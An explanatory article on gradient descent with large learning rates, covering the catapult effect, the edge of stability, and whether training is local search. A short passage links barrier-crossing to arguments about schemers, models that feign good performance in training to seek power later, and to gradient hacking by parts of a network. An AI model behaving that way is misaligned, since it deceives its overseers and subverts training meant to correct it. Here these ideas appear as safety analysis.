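# Large learning rates, momentum and the edge of stability: is gradient descent local search?

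## What "gradient descent is local search" means

Gradient descent is the procedure that trains nearly all modern neural networks. A network computes its output using many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. People often describe this as local search because each step moves from the current weights to slightly better ones nearby. Textbook analysis supports this description by assuming small downhill steps along a smooth path. In practice, the steps are often too large to fit that assumption, and whether training still counts as local search then depends on which of several claims "local" refers to.

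### Loss, gradient and learning rate

It helps to think of the loss as a landscape. Every setting of the weights is a point, and the loss there is the height of the ground. The gradient, written ∇L(w), lists the slope of the loss L with respect to each weight at the point w. It points in the direction of steepest ascent, so gradient descent moves the opposite way:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇L(wₜ)

The number η is the learning rate, or step size. An optimizer is any rule for turning gradients into steps, and gradient descent is the simplest.

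Computing the gradient over the whole training set, called full-batch training, takes a lot of computation, so most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each SGD step averages the gradients of a mini-batch, a small random sample of the examples. In *Special Properties of Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates*, Mohtashami, Jaggi and Stich (2022) write the SGD step as the full gradient plus a random error, both multiplied by η, so a larger learning rate also means more noise. Practitioners usually change η during a run according to a learning-rate schedule. In one experiment, Mohtashami and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They started at η = 0.01 and divided it by ten after 80, 120 and 160 of the 200 passes through the data.

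As η shrinks towards zero and the number of steps grows in proportion, the sequence of points approaches a smooth curve called the gradient flow. It obeys dw/dt = −∇L(w), where the time t is the number of steps multiplied by η. Along this curve the loss changes at the rate −‖∇L(w)‖², so it never increases. *Lectures on Optimization* (Chewi, 2026) proves this with one application of the chain rule and no assumption about the shape of the landscape. Gradient descent is Euler's method for approximating the flow, since each step follows a straight line set by the gradient at its starting point. The error is small when η is small, but when η is large the gradient may change considerably before the step ends.

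### The descent lemma and the threshold 2/η

The second derivatives of the loss measure how fast its slope changes as the weights change. The Hessian is the matrix of these second derivatives. Each of its eigenvectors is a direction in weight space, and the corresponding eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in that direction. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness.

Suppose the curvature never exceeds some number M between the old point and the new one. Then a displacement d changes the loss by at most ∇L(w)·d + (M/2)‖d‖². Putting in the gradient step, d = −η∇L(w), gives the descent lemma:

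L(wₜ₊₁) ≤ L(wₜ) − η(1 − ηM/2)‖∇L(wₜ)‖²

To first order, a gradient step with learning rate η lowers the loss by η‖∇L‖², and curvature can reduce that decrease by at most ½η²M‖∇L‖². The loss therefore falls whenever η is below 2/M, unless the gradient is already zero. Chewi uses the stricter condition η ≤ 1/M, which guarantees at least half of the first-order decrease. Many statements of the lemma assume that a single M bounds the curvature over the whole landscape, but neural network losses often have no such bound. *Flatland* (Galli, Fox and colleagues, 2026) proves a version that needs a bound only along the segment the step covers.

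The lemma gives a sufficient condition. On a quadratic loss one can work out exactly what happens, as Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, do for the one-dimensional case f(x) = ½ax² + bx + c with a > 0. The curvature is a everywhere and the minimum lies at x* = −b/a. The update is xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η(axₜ + b), and subtracting x* from both sides leaves

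xₜ₊₁ − x* = (1 − ηa)(xₜ − x*)

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηa. If ηa is less than 1, the factor is positive and x approaches the minimum from one side. If ηa is between 1 and 2, the factor is negative but smaller than 1 in size, so x jumps across the minimum at every step but still converges. If ηa is above 2, each jump is longer than the last and x diverges. The stability threshold of plain gradient descent is therefore a = 2/η.

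With many weights, each eigenvector of the Hessian behaves like its own one-dimensional problem. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a quadratic whose two curvatures are 20 and 1:

| Learning rate η | Threshold 2/η | Error factor, curvature 20 | Error factor, curvature 1 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 22.2 | −0.8 | 0.91 | Converges in both directions |
| 0.11 | 18.2 | −1.2 | 0.89 | Diverges along the first direction, converges along the second |

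At η = 0.11, the loss can fall for several steps before it diverges. Suppose the error starts at 0.01 in the sharp direction and 1 in the flat one. The loss starts at 0.501 and falls to about 0.087 over ten steps, because most of it comes from the flat direction, where the error is shrinking. But the sharp error grows by a fifth at every step. From the eleventh step on, it contributes most of the loss, which then grows without limit.

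Near any given point, a quadratic approximates a neural network's loss, and the largest curvature of that quadratic is the sharpness at that point. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) defines the "stable region" as the set of weights where the sharpness is at most 2/η. Traditional theory predicts that successful training stays inside this region, but real training often leaves it and recovers.

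### Four claims in one word

Someone who calls gradient descent local may be making any of these claims:

1. Local information: each update uses only gradients measured at points that training has visited.
2. Flow tracking: training stays close to the gradient flow.
3. Steady descent: the loss falls at every step.
4. Confinement: training cannot pass a barrier, meaning a stretch of higher loss between two settings of the weights.

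Whether barriers confine gradient descent matters to a dispute about schemers, models that perform well in training in order to gain power later for goals of their own. One argument holds that a local method could never reach a schemer, because the models along the way would be only half-competent at deception and would score too badly. This argument fails if training can get past such a barrier. Joe Carlsmith discusses arguments like this in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, but cautions that the path may turn out not to matter at all.

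Local information is the safest of the four claims. In the standard model of optimization theory, an algorithm learns about the loss only by querying an "oracle" at chosen points. Chewi describes such oracles as local, since each answer concerns only a neighbourhood of the query. If two losses agree on a tiny region around w, their gradients at w are identical, even if the losses differ everywhere else. This is also true of more elaborate optimizers. Momentum adds earlier gradients into the current step, so the claim covers all visited points, not just the present one. In *Nonsmooth Optimization via Orthogonalized Momentum*, Lai, Lin and Zhang (2026) likewise treat Muon, a newer optimizer that reshapes each update matrix, as a first-order method.

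Some safety arguments already rely on the fact that gradients carry only local information. *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, discusses "gradient hackers", hypothetical parts of a network that would steer the network's own training. The post argues that the gradient measures infinitesimal sensitivities whatever the learning rate, so a network cannot steer training by sitting next to a cliff in the loss, because the gradient does not reflect the cliff. That seems right, but it also means that nothing in the update rule keeps a long step from going over the cliff.

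At small learning rates all four claims hold, which is probably why people treat them as one. Exact gradient flow never raises the loss and follows a continuous path, so it cannot cross a ridge higher than its starting point. The descent lemma extends this to finite steps. Its inequality also covers every shorter step in the same direction, so when η is below 2/M, the loss at every point along the step is lower than at the start, and the step cannot jump over a higher ridge. At larger η, each claim has to be checked separately.

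### How the claims come apart

Flow tracking is the first property to fail, and it fails while the loss is still falling steadily. In the example with curvatures 20 and 1, the factor of −0.8 at η = 0.09 moves the weights to the opposite side of the minimum at every step, whereas gradient flow would approach from one side and never cross. Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent*, find the same regime in a small non-quadratic loss, e^(−x)y². When η times the curvature in y is between 1 and 2, y changes sign and shrinks at each step, so the loss falls along a path quite unlike the flow's.

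How closely real networks follow gradient flow depends partly on the learning rate. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained small networks on CIFAR-10 with ten optimizers and learning rates from about 10⁻⁷ to about 1. At the lowest learning rates, the runs almost coincided once corrected for each optimizer's overall gain, as expected if they all follow the same flow. But those runs hardly lowered the loss in 200,000 steps. Near each optimizer's stability limit, the loss dropped much further, but successive gradients were no longer aligned and the flow was no longer an accurate model. The exact boundaries may not apply to other settings, because the networks were small and the mini-batches were large (4,096 images).

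Training can also approximately follow the flow without lowering the loss at every step. With mini-batches and a very small η, the sampling errors average out over many steps, so the weights stay near the flow, but a single step on an unrepresentative batch can raise the full loss.

An engineer can choose whether to require steady descent. A line search tries a step size, measures the loss at the trial point, and shortens the step if the result is not good enough. The classical form accepts only steps that lower the current loss. Galli and colleagues build on "nonmonotone" versions, which date from 1986 and compare the trial point with a more lenient reference, such as the highest of several recent losses. They prove that with a rule of this kind the gradient still goes to zero under mild conditions, although the loss may rise along the way. Line searches also show that a method can descend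 steadily without using only local information in the strict sense, because they use losses measured at trial points they may then reject.

That leaves confinement, which a toy loss can illustrate. At each x, let the loss be the smaller of ½(x − 10)² and 44.5 + 15x². This is a wide bowl of curvature 1 with its bottom at x = 10, and a narrow pit of curvature 30 is cut into its side with its bottom at x = 0. A ridge separates the two bottoms at about x = 0.36, where the loss is about 46.5.

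A run that starts in the pit at x = −0.3 has an initial loss of 45.85. With η = 0.01, each step multiplies the distance to the bottom of the pit by 0.7, and the run settles at x = 0. With η = 0.1, the factor inside the pit is −2, so the first step lands at x = 0.6, on the far side of the ridge, where the loss is 44.18. Each later step cuts the distance to x = 10 by a tenth. The loss falls at every step, even though the run crosses a barrier. A run that starts at x = 0.1 with the same η goes to −0.2 and then to 0.4, which is also beyond the ridge, but its loss rises from 44.65 to 45.10 to 46.08 before it starts to fall. Both runs with η = 0.1 used only the slope at the points they visited.

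Mohtashami and colleagues prove a general result of this type for a class of losses in any number of dimensions. Each loss has a sharp local minimum inside a region of gentler curvature that slopes towards the global minimum. Gradient descent started near the local minimum converges to it if η is small. If η is above a threshold set by the local minimum's sharpness, but still small enough for the gentler region, gradient descent ends at the global minimum with probability one. The proof involves no noise, so the escape is due to step length alone. The result requires the landscape to meet a list of conditions, and Mohtashami and colleagues do not claim that neural networks meet them.

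Their evidence from a real network is suggestive. They first brought ResNet-18 close to a minimum with SGD at η = 0.001, then continued with full-batch gradient descent, once at 0.001 and once at 0.01. The loss spiked in the 0.01 run, which moved off in a different direction and kept going that way after they cut η back to 0.001 about 400 steps later. This run did pass through higher loss, but that doesn't show that a barrier blocked every other way, since in a space of millions of dimensions there may have been a downhill route around it.

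A rise in the loss is therefore weak evidence that gradient descent has crossed a barrier. At η = 0.11, the loss on the quadratic rises even though the quadratic has a single minimum and no barriers. Mohtashami and colleagues make the same distinction for networks, writing that the small rises caused by oscillating about a fixed centre are "not the same as escaping".

When large steps change where gradient descent ends up, they may also make the endpoint hard to predict. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) analyses matrix factorization, the problem of writing a matrix as a product of other matrices, at learning rates close to the largest at which gradient descent still converges. In the simplest version, which factorizes a single number, an arbitrarily small change in the starting point can send gradient descent to a different global minimum, possibly one with enormous weights,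 or to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a minimum. At smaller learning rates, the dynamics are stable.

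## A two-layer linear network: the catapult

Large steps can change where training ends even in a very simple network. In *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020) worked out the full behaviour of a two-layer linear network trained on a single example. For a range of learning rates, the loss first climbs steeply, and training then converges to a flatter minimum than it would with small steps. They call this the catapult effect.

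### The model and its two equations

The network has one input, n hidden units and one output. The vector u holds the weights from the input to the hidden units, and v holds the weights from the hidden units to the output. The training example has input 1 and target 0. On this example the output is f = u·v/√n, and the loss is half the squared error, L = f²/2. The loss is zero whenever u and v are perpendicular, so the minima form a large continuous set.

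The other quantity that matters is

λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/n

This is the squared length of the gradient of f, and at any minimum it equals the sharpness. A gradient step subtracts ηfv/√n from u and ηfu/√n from v. Multiplying out the new f and the new λ gives

fₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλₜ + η²fₜ²/n) fₜ

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + (ηfₜ²/n)(ηλₜ − 4)

These equations are exact and contain no individual weights, so two numbers are enough to follow a network with 2n weights. The first equation resembles the update on a quadratic loss, but the curvature also changes, by an amount proportional to f².

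### Three phases of the learning rate

When n is large and f starts at an ordinary size, the terms divided by n are negligible at first, so λ stays near its initial value λ₀ and each step multiplies f by about 1 − ηλ₀. If η is below 2/λ₀, this factor has absolute value below 1, and f reaches zero before λ has changed noticeably. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the lazy phase, in which the weights move so little that the network behaves like its linear approximation at the starting point.

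In the catapult phase, η is between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, and f at first grows in size at every step. On a quadratic it would grow forever, but in the network |f| reaches the order of √n after roughly log n steps, and f²/n is then no longer negligible. Since ηλ is below 4, the bracket in the second equation is negative, so a large f reduces λ. Once λ is below 2/η, f can shrink to zero. It cannot diverge, because that would make λ negative, and λ is a sum of squares.

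If η is above 4/λ₀, the bracket is positive and λ can only rise. This keeps ηλ above 4, so f cannot converge to zero and training diverges.

### A worked example

Take n = 100, λ₀ = 2 and f₀ = 1. The catapult phase runs from η = 1 to η = 2. With η = 1.5, the stability threshold 2/η is about 1.33, and the equations give:

| Step | f | λ | Loss | Factor applied to f next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.000 | 0.50 | −1.98 |
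| 1 | −1.98 | 1.985 | 1.96 | −1.89 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 1.925 | 6.98 | −1.57 |
| 3 | −5.88 | 1.692 | 17.28 | −0.76 |
| 4 | 4.47 | 0.934 | 9.99 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.155 | 0.023 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.152 | 0.014 | 0.77 |

For the first two steps, training looks like gradient descent diverging on a quadratic. The loss turns around at step 3, while λ is still above 1.33, because the term η²f²/n has grown to 0.78 and cancels part of the overshoot. But that term vanishes as f shrinks, so training could not have converged if λ had stayed high. From step 5 on, f falls by a little under a quarter at each step, and λ settles near 0.15.

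Gradient flow from the same weights would end at λ ≈ 1.99, and gradient descent with η = 0.75 ends at about 1.98. All three runs bring the loss to zero, but the catapult ends at a minimum about thirteen times flatter than the other two. It gets there by shrinking the weights. The sum of their squares, nλ, drops from 200 to about 15.

### Tests on nonlinear networks

Lewkowycz and colleagues tested the predicted boundaries 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀ on ordinary networks. In these networks, λ is the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that records how similar the gradients of the network's outputs are for each pair of training examples. They estimated λ₀ before training, then trained the same initial network at many learning rates, using squared error and SGD without momentum, and tracked the loss and λ. The networks included a fully connected one with three hidden layers, trained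 on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and a Wide ResNet (a ResNet with extra-wide layers), trained on CIFAR-10.

At learning rates below 2/λ₀, λ hardly moved. Between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, it fell below 2/η, although in the Wide ResNet it rose first. The loss rose and fell back within ten steps. The lower boundary therefore carried over well, but the upper one did not. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, trained at learning rates up to about 12/λ₀. With tanh, a smooth alternative to ReLU, the limit was closer to 4/λ₀. Lewkowycz and colleagues suggest that ReLU may reduce curvature through a separate mechanism, but leave this open.

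After a catapult, training may become nearly lazy again around the network's new weights. Lewkowycz and colleagues replaced a small ReLU network with its linear approximation, once at step 0 and once at step 10. The step-10 approximation matched the full network's accuracy for learning rates up to about 4/λ₀, well into the range where the step-0 approximation fails.

They also tested whether catapults improve test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, where 2/λ₀ was about 0.14 for the Wide ResNet, they trained with each learning rate for 12,000 steps. Test accuracy peaked above 0.14, close to 12/λ₀, and dropped sharply at larger rates. This comparison favours large learning rates, since small steps make less progress in the same number of updates. So they also ran each learning rate for 3,360/η steps, which equalizes η times the number of steps, and finished every run with 4,800 steps at a learning rate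 of 0.035. The best accuracy was still above 0.14. In a plainer convolutional network, however, accuracy under the equalized schedule was flat up to the limit and unrelated to curvature. The evidence that catapults happen is thus stronger than the evidence that they improve accuracy. Most of the comparisons used a single random initialization, and none used cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

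The limit of 12/λ₀ turned out not to be general. Kalra and Barkeshli (2023), in *Phase diagram of early training dynamics in deep networks*, varied depth and width, and scaled the learning rate by the initial sharpness of the Hessian instead of the kernel eigenvalue. Their results for two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 were:

| Network | Loss first rises at η × initial sharpness | Training diverges above |
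|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, 512 channels | 2.82 | 17.14 |
| 10 layers, 128 channels | 36.75 | 48.50 |

Kalra and Barkeshli (2024) later studied warmup, the practice of raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training, in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* They found that the learning rate at which the loss first rises can be as high as 40 divided by the initial sharpness. That is twenty times the stability threshold computed from the initial sharpness, but the sharpness drops during the first few steps, so this threshold soon stops applying.

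The two-layer model behaves in the same way when it is narrow. If n is reduced from 100 to 2, with λ₀ = 2, f₀ = 1 and η = 1.5 unchanged, the term η²f²/n matters from the start, and the first factor is −0.875 instead of −1.98. The loss falls from 0.50 to 0.38 on the first step and never rises during the run. The same step lowers λ to 1.25, which is already below the threshold.

### Was there a barrier?

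Despite the name "catapult", the two-layer model has no barrier that training must cross. A path along which the loss never rises connects any starting point to any minimum. Multiplying every weight by a number s between 0 and 1 multiplies the output by s² and the loss by s⁴, so the loss falls along the straight line from any starting point to the origin. The loss then stays at zero along the straight line from the origin to any minimum.

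In the worked example, the loss falls continuously from 0.50 to 0.023 along the straight line from the initial weights to the weights at step 5, whereas during training it rose to 17 before reaching the same point.

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates the geometry with just two weights and the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. The minima lie along the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1, which forms the floor of a curved valley. The curvature across the valley is w₁² + w₂², which is large far out along the axes and smallest, at 2, where w₁ = w₂ = 1. In a run that started on the steep part with η = 0.95, the loss rose tenfold within two steps, and the run settled where the curvature was 2.01, just under the threshold of 2.11. With very small steps, gradient descent would have stopped at the nearest stretch of floor, because the floor has no slope. With large steps, it bounces between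 the walls until it reaches a part of the valley wide enough for it to settle.

Kalra and Barkeshli tested for a barrier in real networks. They trained each network for ten steps, then measured the loss along the straight line from the initial weights to the final ones. They counted a barrier if the loss anywhere on the line was higher than at the start. In the five-layer network, the loss began to rise during training at a learning rate of 2.82 divided by the initial sharpness, but a barrier appeared only from 5.65 divided by the initial sharpness. In the ten-layer network they found no barrier at all. So for a range of learning rates, the loss rose during training even though the straight line to the same final weights never exceeded the initial loss.

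Even if the loss rises along the straight line between two points, another path may avoid the rise, so it is still open whether the larger catapults cross a real barrier. The catapult refutes two of the four claims about locality, flow tracking and steady descent, but this evidence doesn't show that it is a counterexample to confinement.

### Later proofs and their limits

Later work has extended the theory, always in small models. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase*, proved that a two-layer linear network also has a catapult phase under the logistic loss, a standard loss for two-class problems. Their proof uses two examples with the same input and opposite labels, so no classifier can get both right. On the same data, a one-layer linear model has no catapult, and when its learning rate is too large, it oscillates or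 its loss stays high. This difference supports the idea that the catapult depends on multiplying layers together, which lets the curvature change. The three phases do not carry over to data that a straight boundary can separate, because the loss then approaches its lowest value only as the weights grow to infinity.

Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* that a catapult occurs in a network with two ReLU units trained to separate the point 0 from the points −1 and 1. For a range of starting weights, a large enough constant learning rate η makes the loss spike once, to a height proportional to η. The loss is then exponentially small after two to five updates.

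No barrier is involved here either. The network has two biases and an input weight w, whose sign makes no difference to the classifier. All these updates stay in a region where the loss is a convex function of |w| and the biases, so on a straight line in those coordinates, the loss never exceeds the larger of its values at the two ends. But large steps can also make training fail in this model. Next to the good region is a dead one, where both hidden units output zero on all three points. A run that lands there never leaves, and its loss stays above 1.9.

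With SGD, chance also affects whether a catapult happens. *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Gess and Heydecker, 2026) analyses the two-layer linear network with many inputs of different sizes, all with target 0, and one random example per step. While f is still small compared with √n, a step on an input of size s multiplies f by about 1 − ηλs². Suppose ηλs² is 2.5 for half the examples and 0.25 for the other half. The factors have absolute values 1.5 and 0.75, and their product is 1.125, so f grows in the long run and a large spike is almost certain. If the smaller value of ηλs² is 0.75, the product is only 0.375, so f usually shrinks and a spike requires an unusual run of large examples.

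Gess and Heydecker prove that the probability of a large spike falls only as a power of the width, and they give a case where it is still about a quarter at n = 10¹². They also prove that, in this model, λ is exponentially unlikely to fall substantially without a large spike. A similar result holds for ReLU units if the initial weights satisfy a special condition, but the network then has two curvatures, and a spike can lower one while raising the other. Both results assume one-dimensional inputs.

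The catapult also cannot fully explain the success of large learning rates. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) examined the same two-layer model with the initial weights scaled as most practitioners scale them. The largest stable learning rate then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but wide networks in practice remain stable at larger rates.

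## Full-batch training on CIFAR-10: the edge of stability

In the two-layer model, training is unstable from the first step because the learning rate is too large for the initial weights, and a single catapult ends the instability. In ordinary networks, a learning rate that is safe at the start often becomes too large later, because the curvature rises as the network learns. Cohen and colleagues showed this in 2021 by training many networks with plain gradient descent and measuring the sharpness throughout. The sharpness typically rose until it reached 2/η and then stayed close to that value. After that, the loss fluctuated over short periods but kept falling over long ones. They named this regime the edge of stability.

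### The main experiment

The main network had two hidden layers of 200 tanh units and learned to classify 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Every gradient was computed on all 5,000 images, so there was no mini-batch noise.

In one run, Cohen and colleagues used squared error and a learning rate of 2/600, small enough that the sharpness never reached the threshold of 600. Apart from a brief dip at the start, the sharpness rose continually until the network classified 99% of the images correctly. They call this rise progressive sharpening.

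They then trained the same network at η = 0.01, which lowers the threshold to 200. When the sharpness reached 200, the weights began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, and each jump was longer than the last. As in the quadratic example with curvatures 20 and 1, the loss kept falling until the oscillation was large enough to raise it. The loss spiked about 215 steps after the sharpness crossed 200. (At a sharpness of 205, for example, the oscillation would grow by 5% per step, or about 36,000-fold in 215 steps.) On a quadratic the loss would have kept climbing, but here it came back down and continued to improve unevenly. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200.

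In another run, Cohen and colleagues trained at η = 2/200 for 6,000 steps and then cut η to 2/300. The sharpness started rising at once and stopped only when it reached the new threshold of 300. They got the same result with a convolutional network and with cross-entropy loss. Training therefore raises the sharpness until it reaches a limit set by the learning rate, even when the network could reach sharper regions.

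More than one eigenvalue of the Hessian can reach 2/η. With squared error, each of the six largest rose to just above 2/η. With cross-entropy, some of the smaller of the six levelled off below it.

### The cost of staying below the threshold

A very small η avoids the edge of stability but makes training slow. With cross-entropy, the main network needed 3,700 steps at a learning rate that kept training stable throughout, and 1,000 at a larger one.

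The difference is much greater for standard architectures. Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet and two versions of VGG, an older convolutional design, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The ResNet and one VGG used batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network. To see how far the sharpness would rise without instability, they approximated gradient flow with the Runge–Kutta method, which is more accurate than Euler's, and shortened its steps as the sharpness grew. The highest sharpness along the flow determines the largest stable learning rate. Dividing the flow's duration by that rate gives the number of steps that stable training would need.

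| Network | Training accuracy reached | Initial sharpness | Highest sharpness under gradient flow | Steps needed at the largest stable η | Steps taken at a larger η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG with batch normalization | 99% | 6.38 | 2,227.6 | 16,622 | 329 (η = 0.16) |
| VGG without it | 37.1% | 0.64 | 2,461.8 | 9,876 | 355 (η = 0.16) |
| ResNet | 43.2% | 1.07 | 760.6 | 26,923 | 99 (η = 2.0) |

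Stable training would thus take about 50 times as many steps for the first VGG, 28 times for the second and 272 times for the ResNet. The last two comparisons stop at low accuracy because simulating gradient flow any further would have taken too much computation. For these networks, any practical learning rate leads to the edge of stability.

The pattern also held in smaller tests. Cohen and colleagues trained eleven networks with different architectures and activation functions on the 5,000 images, using both losses. They also tested a transformer (the architecture behind language models) trained on Wikipedia text, a small regression task and a 20-layer linear network. In each case the sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there. Gradient descent with momentum behaves the same way, but with a different threshold.

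### Why it matters that there was no noise

Hardly anyone trains networks with full-batch gradient descent, but it is useful here because the loss can rise only if a step is too long for the curvature. With mini-batches, an unrepresentative batch can also raise the loss, so an uneven loss curve is weak evidence about step length. With the full batch, the descent lemma applies directly. If a step raises the loss, the factor 1 − ηM/2 must be negative, so the curvature somewhere along that step must exceed 2/η.

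Minibatch noise would also have obscured the value 2/η, because under SGD the sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value, and smaller batches tend to keep it lower. When Cohen and colleagues trained the main network with large batches, the sharpness again rose to 2/η, but with small batches it stayed below that value. Their precise result therefore covers only full-batch training, and extending it to SGD requires a different measure of curvature.

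### Which assumptions fail

Many convergence proofs assume that the sharpness stays below 2/η along the training path, and conclude that the loss falls at every step. At the edge of stability, both the assumption and the conclusion are false. Researchers already knew that SGD does not lower the loss at every step, but often assumed that full-batch gradient descent would.

The local quadratic approximation also stops predicting what training will do next once the sharpness reaches 2/η. Cohen and colleagues tested it by switching, in the middle of a run, from the real loss to its quadratic approximation at the current weights. The two loss curves nearly coincided if the switch came before the sharpness reached 2/η. After that point, gradient descent on the approximation quickly diverged, while training on the real loss kept making progress. Training on the real loss doesn't diverge because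 the oscillation itself reduces the sharpness, a feedback that a quadratic leaves out.

The results also count against an old rule for choosing the learning rate, which sets η at each step to 1 divided by the current sharpness. This choice maximizes the decrease in loss that the descent lemma guarantees, but it keeps lowering η as the sharpness rises. In a test on the main network, the rule did worse than a fixed η of 1 divided by the initial sharpness, even though the fixed rate often raised the loss.

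Of the four claims about locality, steady descent clearly fails. Flow tracking holds for longer than the quadratic examples might suggest. In networks made of smooth functions, and in the two VGGs and the ResNet, gradient descent stayed very close to gradient flow until the sharpness reached 2/η, and left it soon afterwards. This is probably because displacements in sharp directions die out below that threshold. However, the transformer and the 20-layer linear network departed from the flow from the beginning.

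Gradient flow from the same initial weights also brought the main network to 99% accuracy, so a downhill route to a good solution existed. Larger steps led to a different, flatter solution. Cohen and colleagues did not test whether a barrier separated that solution from the initial weights, so the experiments do not show that training got past one.

### Earlier observations

Several researchers had seen parts of this before. For their 2018 paper *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, Wu, Ma and E trained two small networks with full-batch gradient descent until the loss was close to zero, and measured the sharpness where training ended. One network learned to tell airplanes from automobiles in 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the other learned from 1,000 pictures of clothing in FashionMNIST.

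| η | 2/η | Final sharpness, CIFAR-10 | Final sharpness, FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 198.9 | 53.5 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 39.8 | 39.3 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.9 |

Stability only requires the final sharpness to be at most 2/η, so Wu and colleagues were surprised that most of the values were nearly equal to 2/η. They suggested that sharp minima might be more common than flat ones. Progressive sharpening is a better explanation, since it pushes the sharpness up to the threshold during training. It also explains the outlier of 53.5, if the network finished learning FashionMNIST before its sharpness reached 200.

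Others were studying SGD. Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues, in *On the Relation Between the Sharpest Directions of DNN Loss* (2018), found that SGD soon reaches regions where its steps are too long for the sharpest direction. On average a step overshot the minimum in that direction, and would have raised the loss if it had moved in the sharpest directions alone. They also saw the sharpness rise early in training, to a peak that was lower for larger learning rates and smaller batches. When they removed all movement along the sharpest direction, the sharpness rose further than usual, which suggests that the oscillation was holding it down. (Xing and others reported in the same year that full-batch training bounces between "valley walls".)

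A 2020 paper by Jastrzębski, Szymczak and others came closest to identifying the edge of stability. It assumed that SGD raises the sharpness while training is stable and lowers it once training is unstable. For full-batch training, this assumption predicts the edge of stability, and Cohen and colleagues credit the paper with the conjecture. But its experiments all used SGD, where its formula for the threshold does not appear to be accurate, so they did not show the phenomenon.

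### Where the sharpness rises less

In some settings, progressive sharpening is weak enough that a learning rate can be both stable and reasonably fast. Cohen and colleagues measured its strength under gradient flow and found less of it in shallow networks, on small datasets and on easy tasks. To test the effect of task difficulty, they trained a network with one hidden layer to fit 20 points on a polynomial curve, and raised the polynomial's degree to make the curve harder to fit. The sharpness grew by a factor of 1.2 for degree 3, 3.2 for degree 4 and 63.5 for degree 5.

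With cross-entropy, wider networks also sharpened less, across widths of 32 to 1,024 units per layer. This agrees with the theory of infinitely wide networks, which predicts that the Hessian hardly changes during training under one common scaling of the weights. Yoo, Song and Yun (2025), in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, found that the trend may not hold for squared error. Width doesn't seem to prevent sharpening in the networks people use, since the VGGs and the ResNet sharpened enormously. Either the trend doesn't apply to those architectures or their usual widths are still too narrow to prevent it.

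Depth also affects where training ends. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a five-layer ReLU network from the same initial weights at several learning rates, and each run ended with a sharpness very close to 2/η. A two-layer linear network ended well below this threshold, as such networks do after a catapult. A network with four layers of one weight each can also end near the threshold. On the loss ½(1 − xyzw)² with η = 0.2, where the threshold is 10, many starting points led to minima with a sharpness between 9.9 and 10.

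With cross-entropy, the sharpness usually falls near the end of training, even in networks where it rose strongly earlier. For two classes, the loss on an example has a second derivative of p(1 − p) with respect to the network's output, where p is the network's probability for the correct class. This is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and about 0.01 when p = 0.99. Once the network classifies most examples correctly, it can lower the loss further by scaling up its outputs, which brings p closer to 1 and flattens the loss. The gradients of the outputs with respect to the weights keep growing, so the process behind progressive sharpening continues even while the sharpness falls.

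There were also smaller exceptions. In some ReLU networks, the sharpness levelled off and the loss became uneven slightly before the sharpness reached 2/η. With batch normalization and very small learning rates, the sharpness sometimes stayed below 2/η at the points gradient descent visited but reached it between successive points. In the 20-layer linear network, the sharpness reached 2/η, but the loss fell steadily except for one brief rise.

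### Why the sharpness rises

The sharpness S grows when a step that lowers the loss L also moves the weights towards higher sharpness. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) writes this condition as −∇L·∇S > 0. It is harder to explain why training so often satisfies it.

A network with two weights shows one reason sharpness can rise during training. Its output is uv and the target is 10, so the loss is ½(uv − 10)². If gradient flow starts at u = v = 1, the sharpness falls from 9 to 5, then climbs to 20 at the minimum, where u and v are both about 3.16. The weights have to grow to reach the target, and the output becomes more sensitive to each weight as the other grows. In the catapult model the target was zero, so the weights did not have to grow, and gradient flow could only reduce λ.

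Yoo and colleagues extend this reasoning to real data, using a linear network with one unit per layer. They define the difficulty of a dataset as

Q = Σ dᵢ²/σᵢ²

Here σᵢ measures how strongly the inputs vary along their i-th main direction, and dᵢ is the part of the labels that depends on that direction. Q is large when the labels depend on features that vary little, because the network then needs large weights to use them. For the two-layer version, Yoo and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the sharpness at any minimum in terms of Q and the difference in size between the layers. For the example with target 10, Q is 100 and both bounds equal 20.

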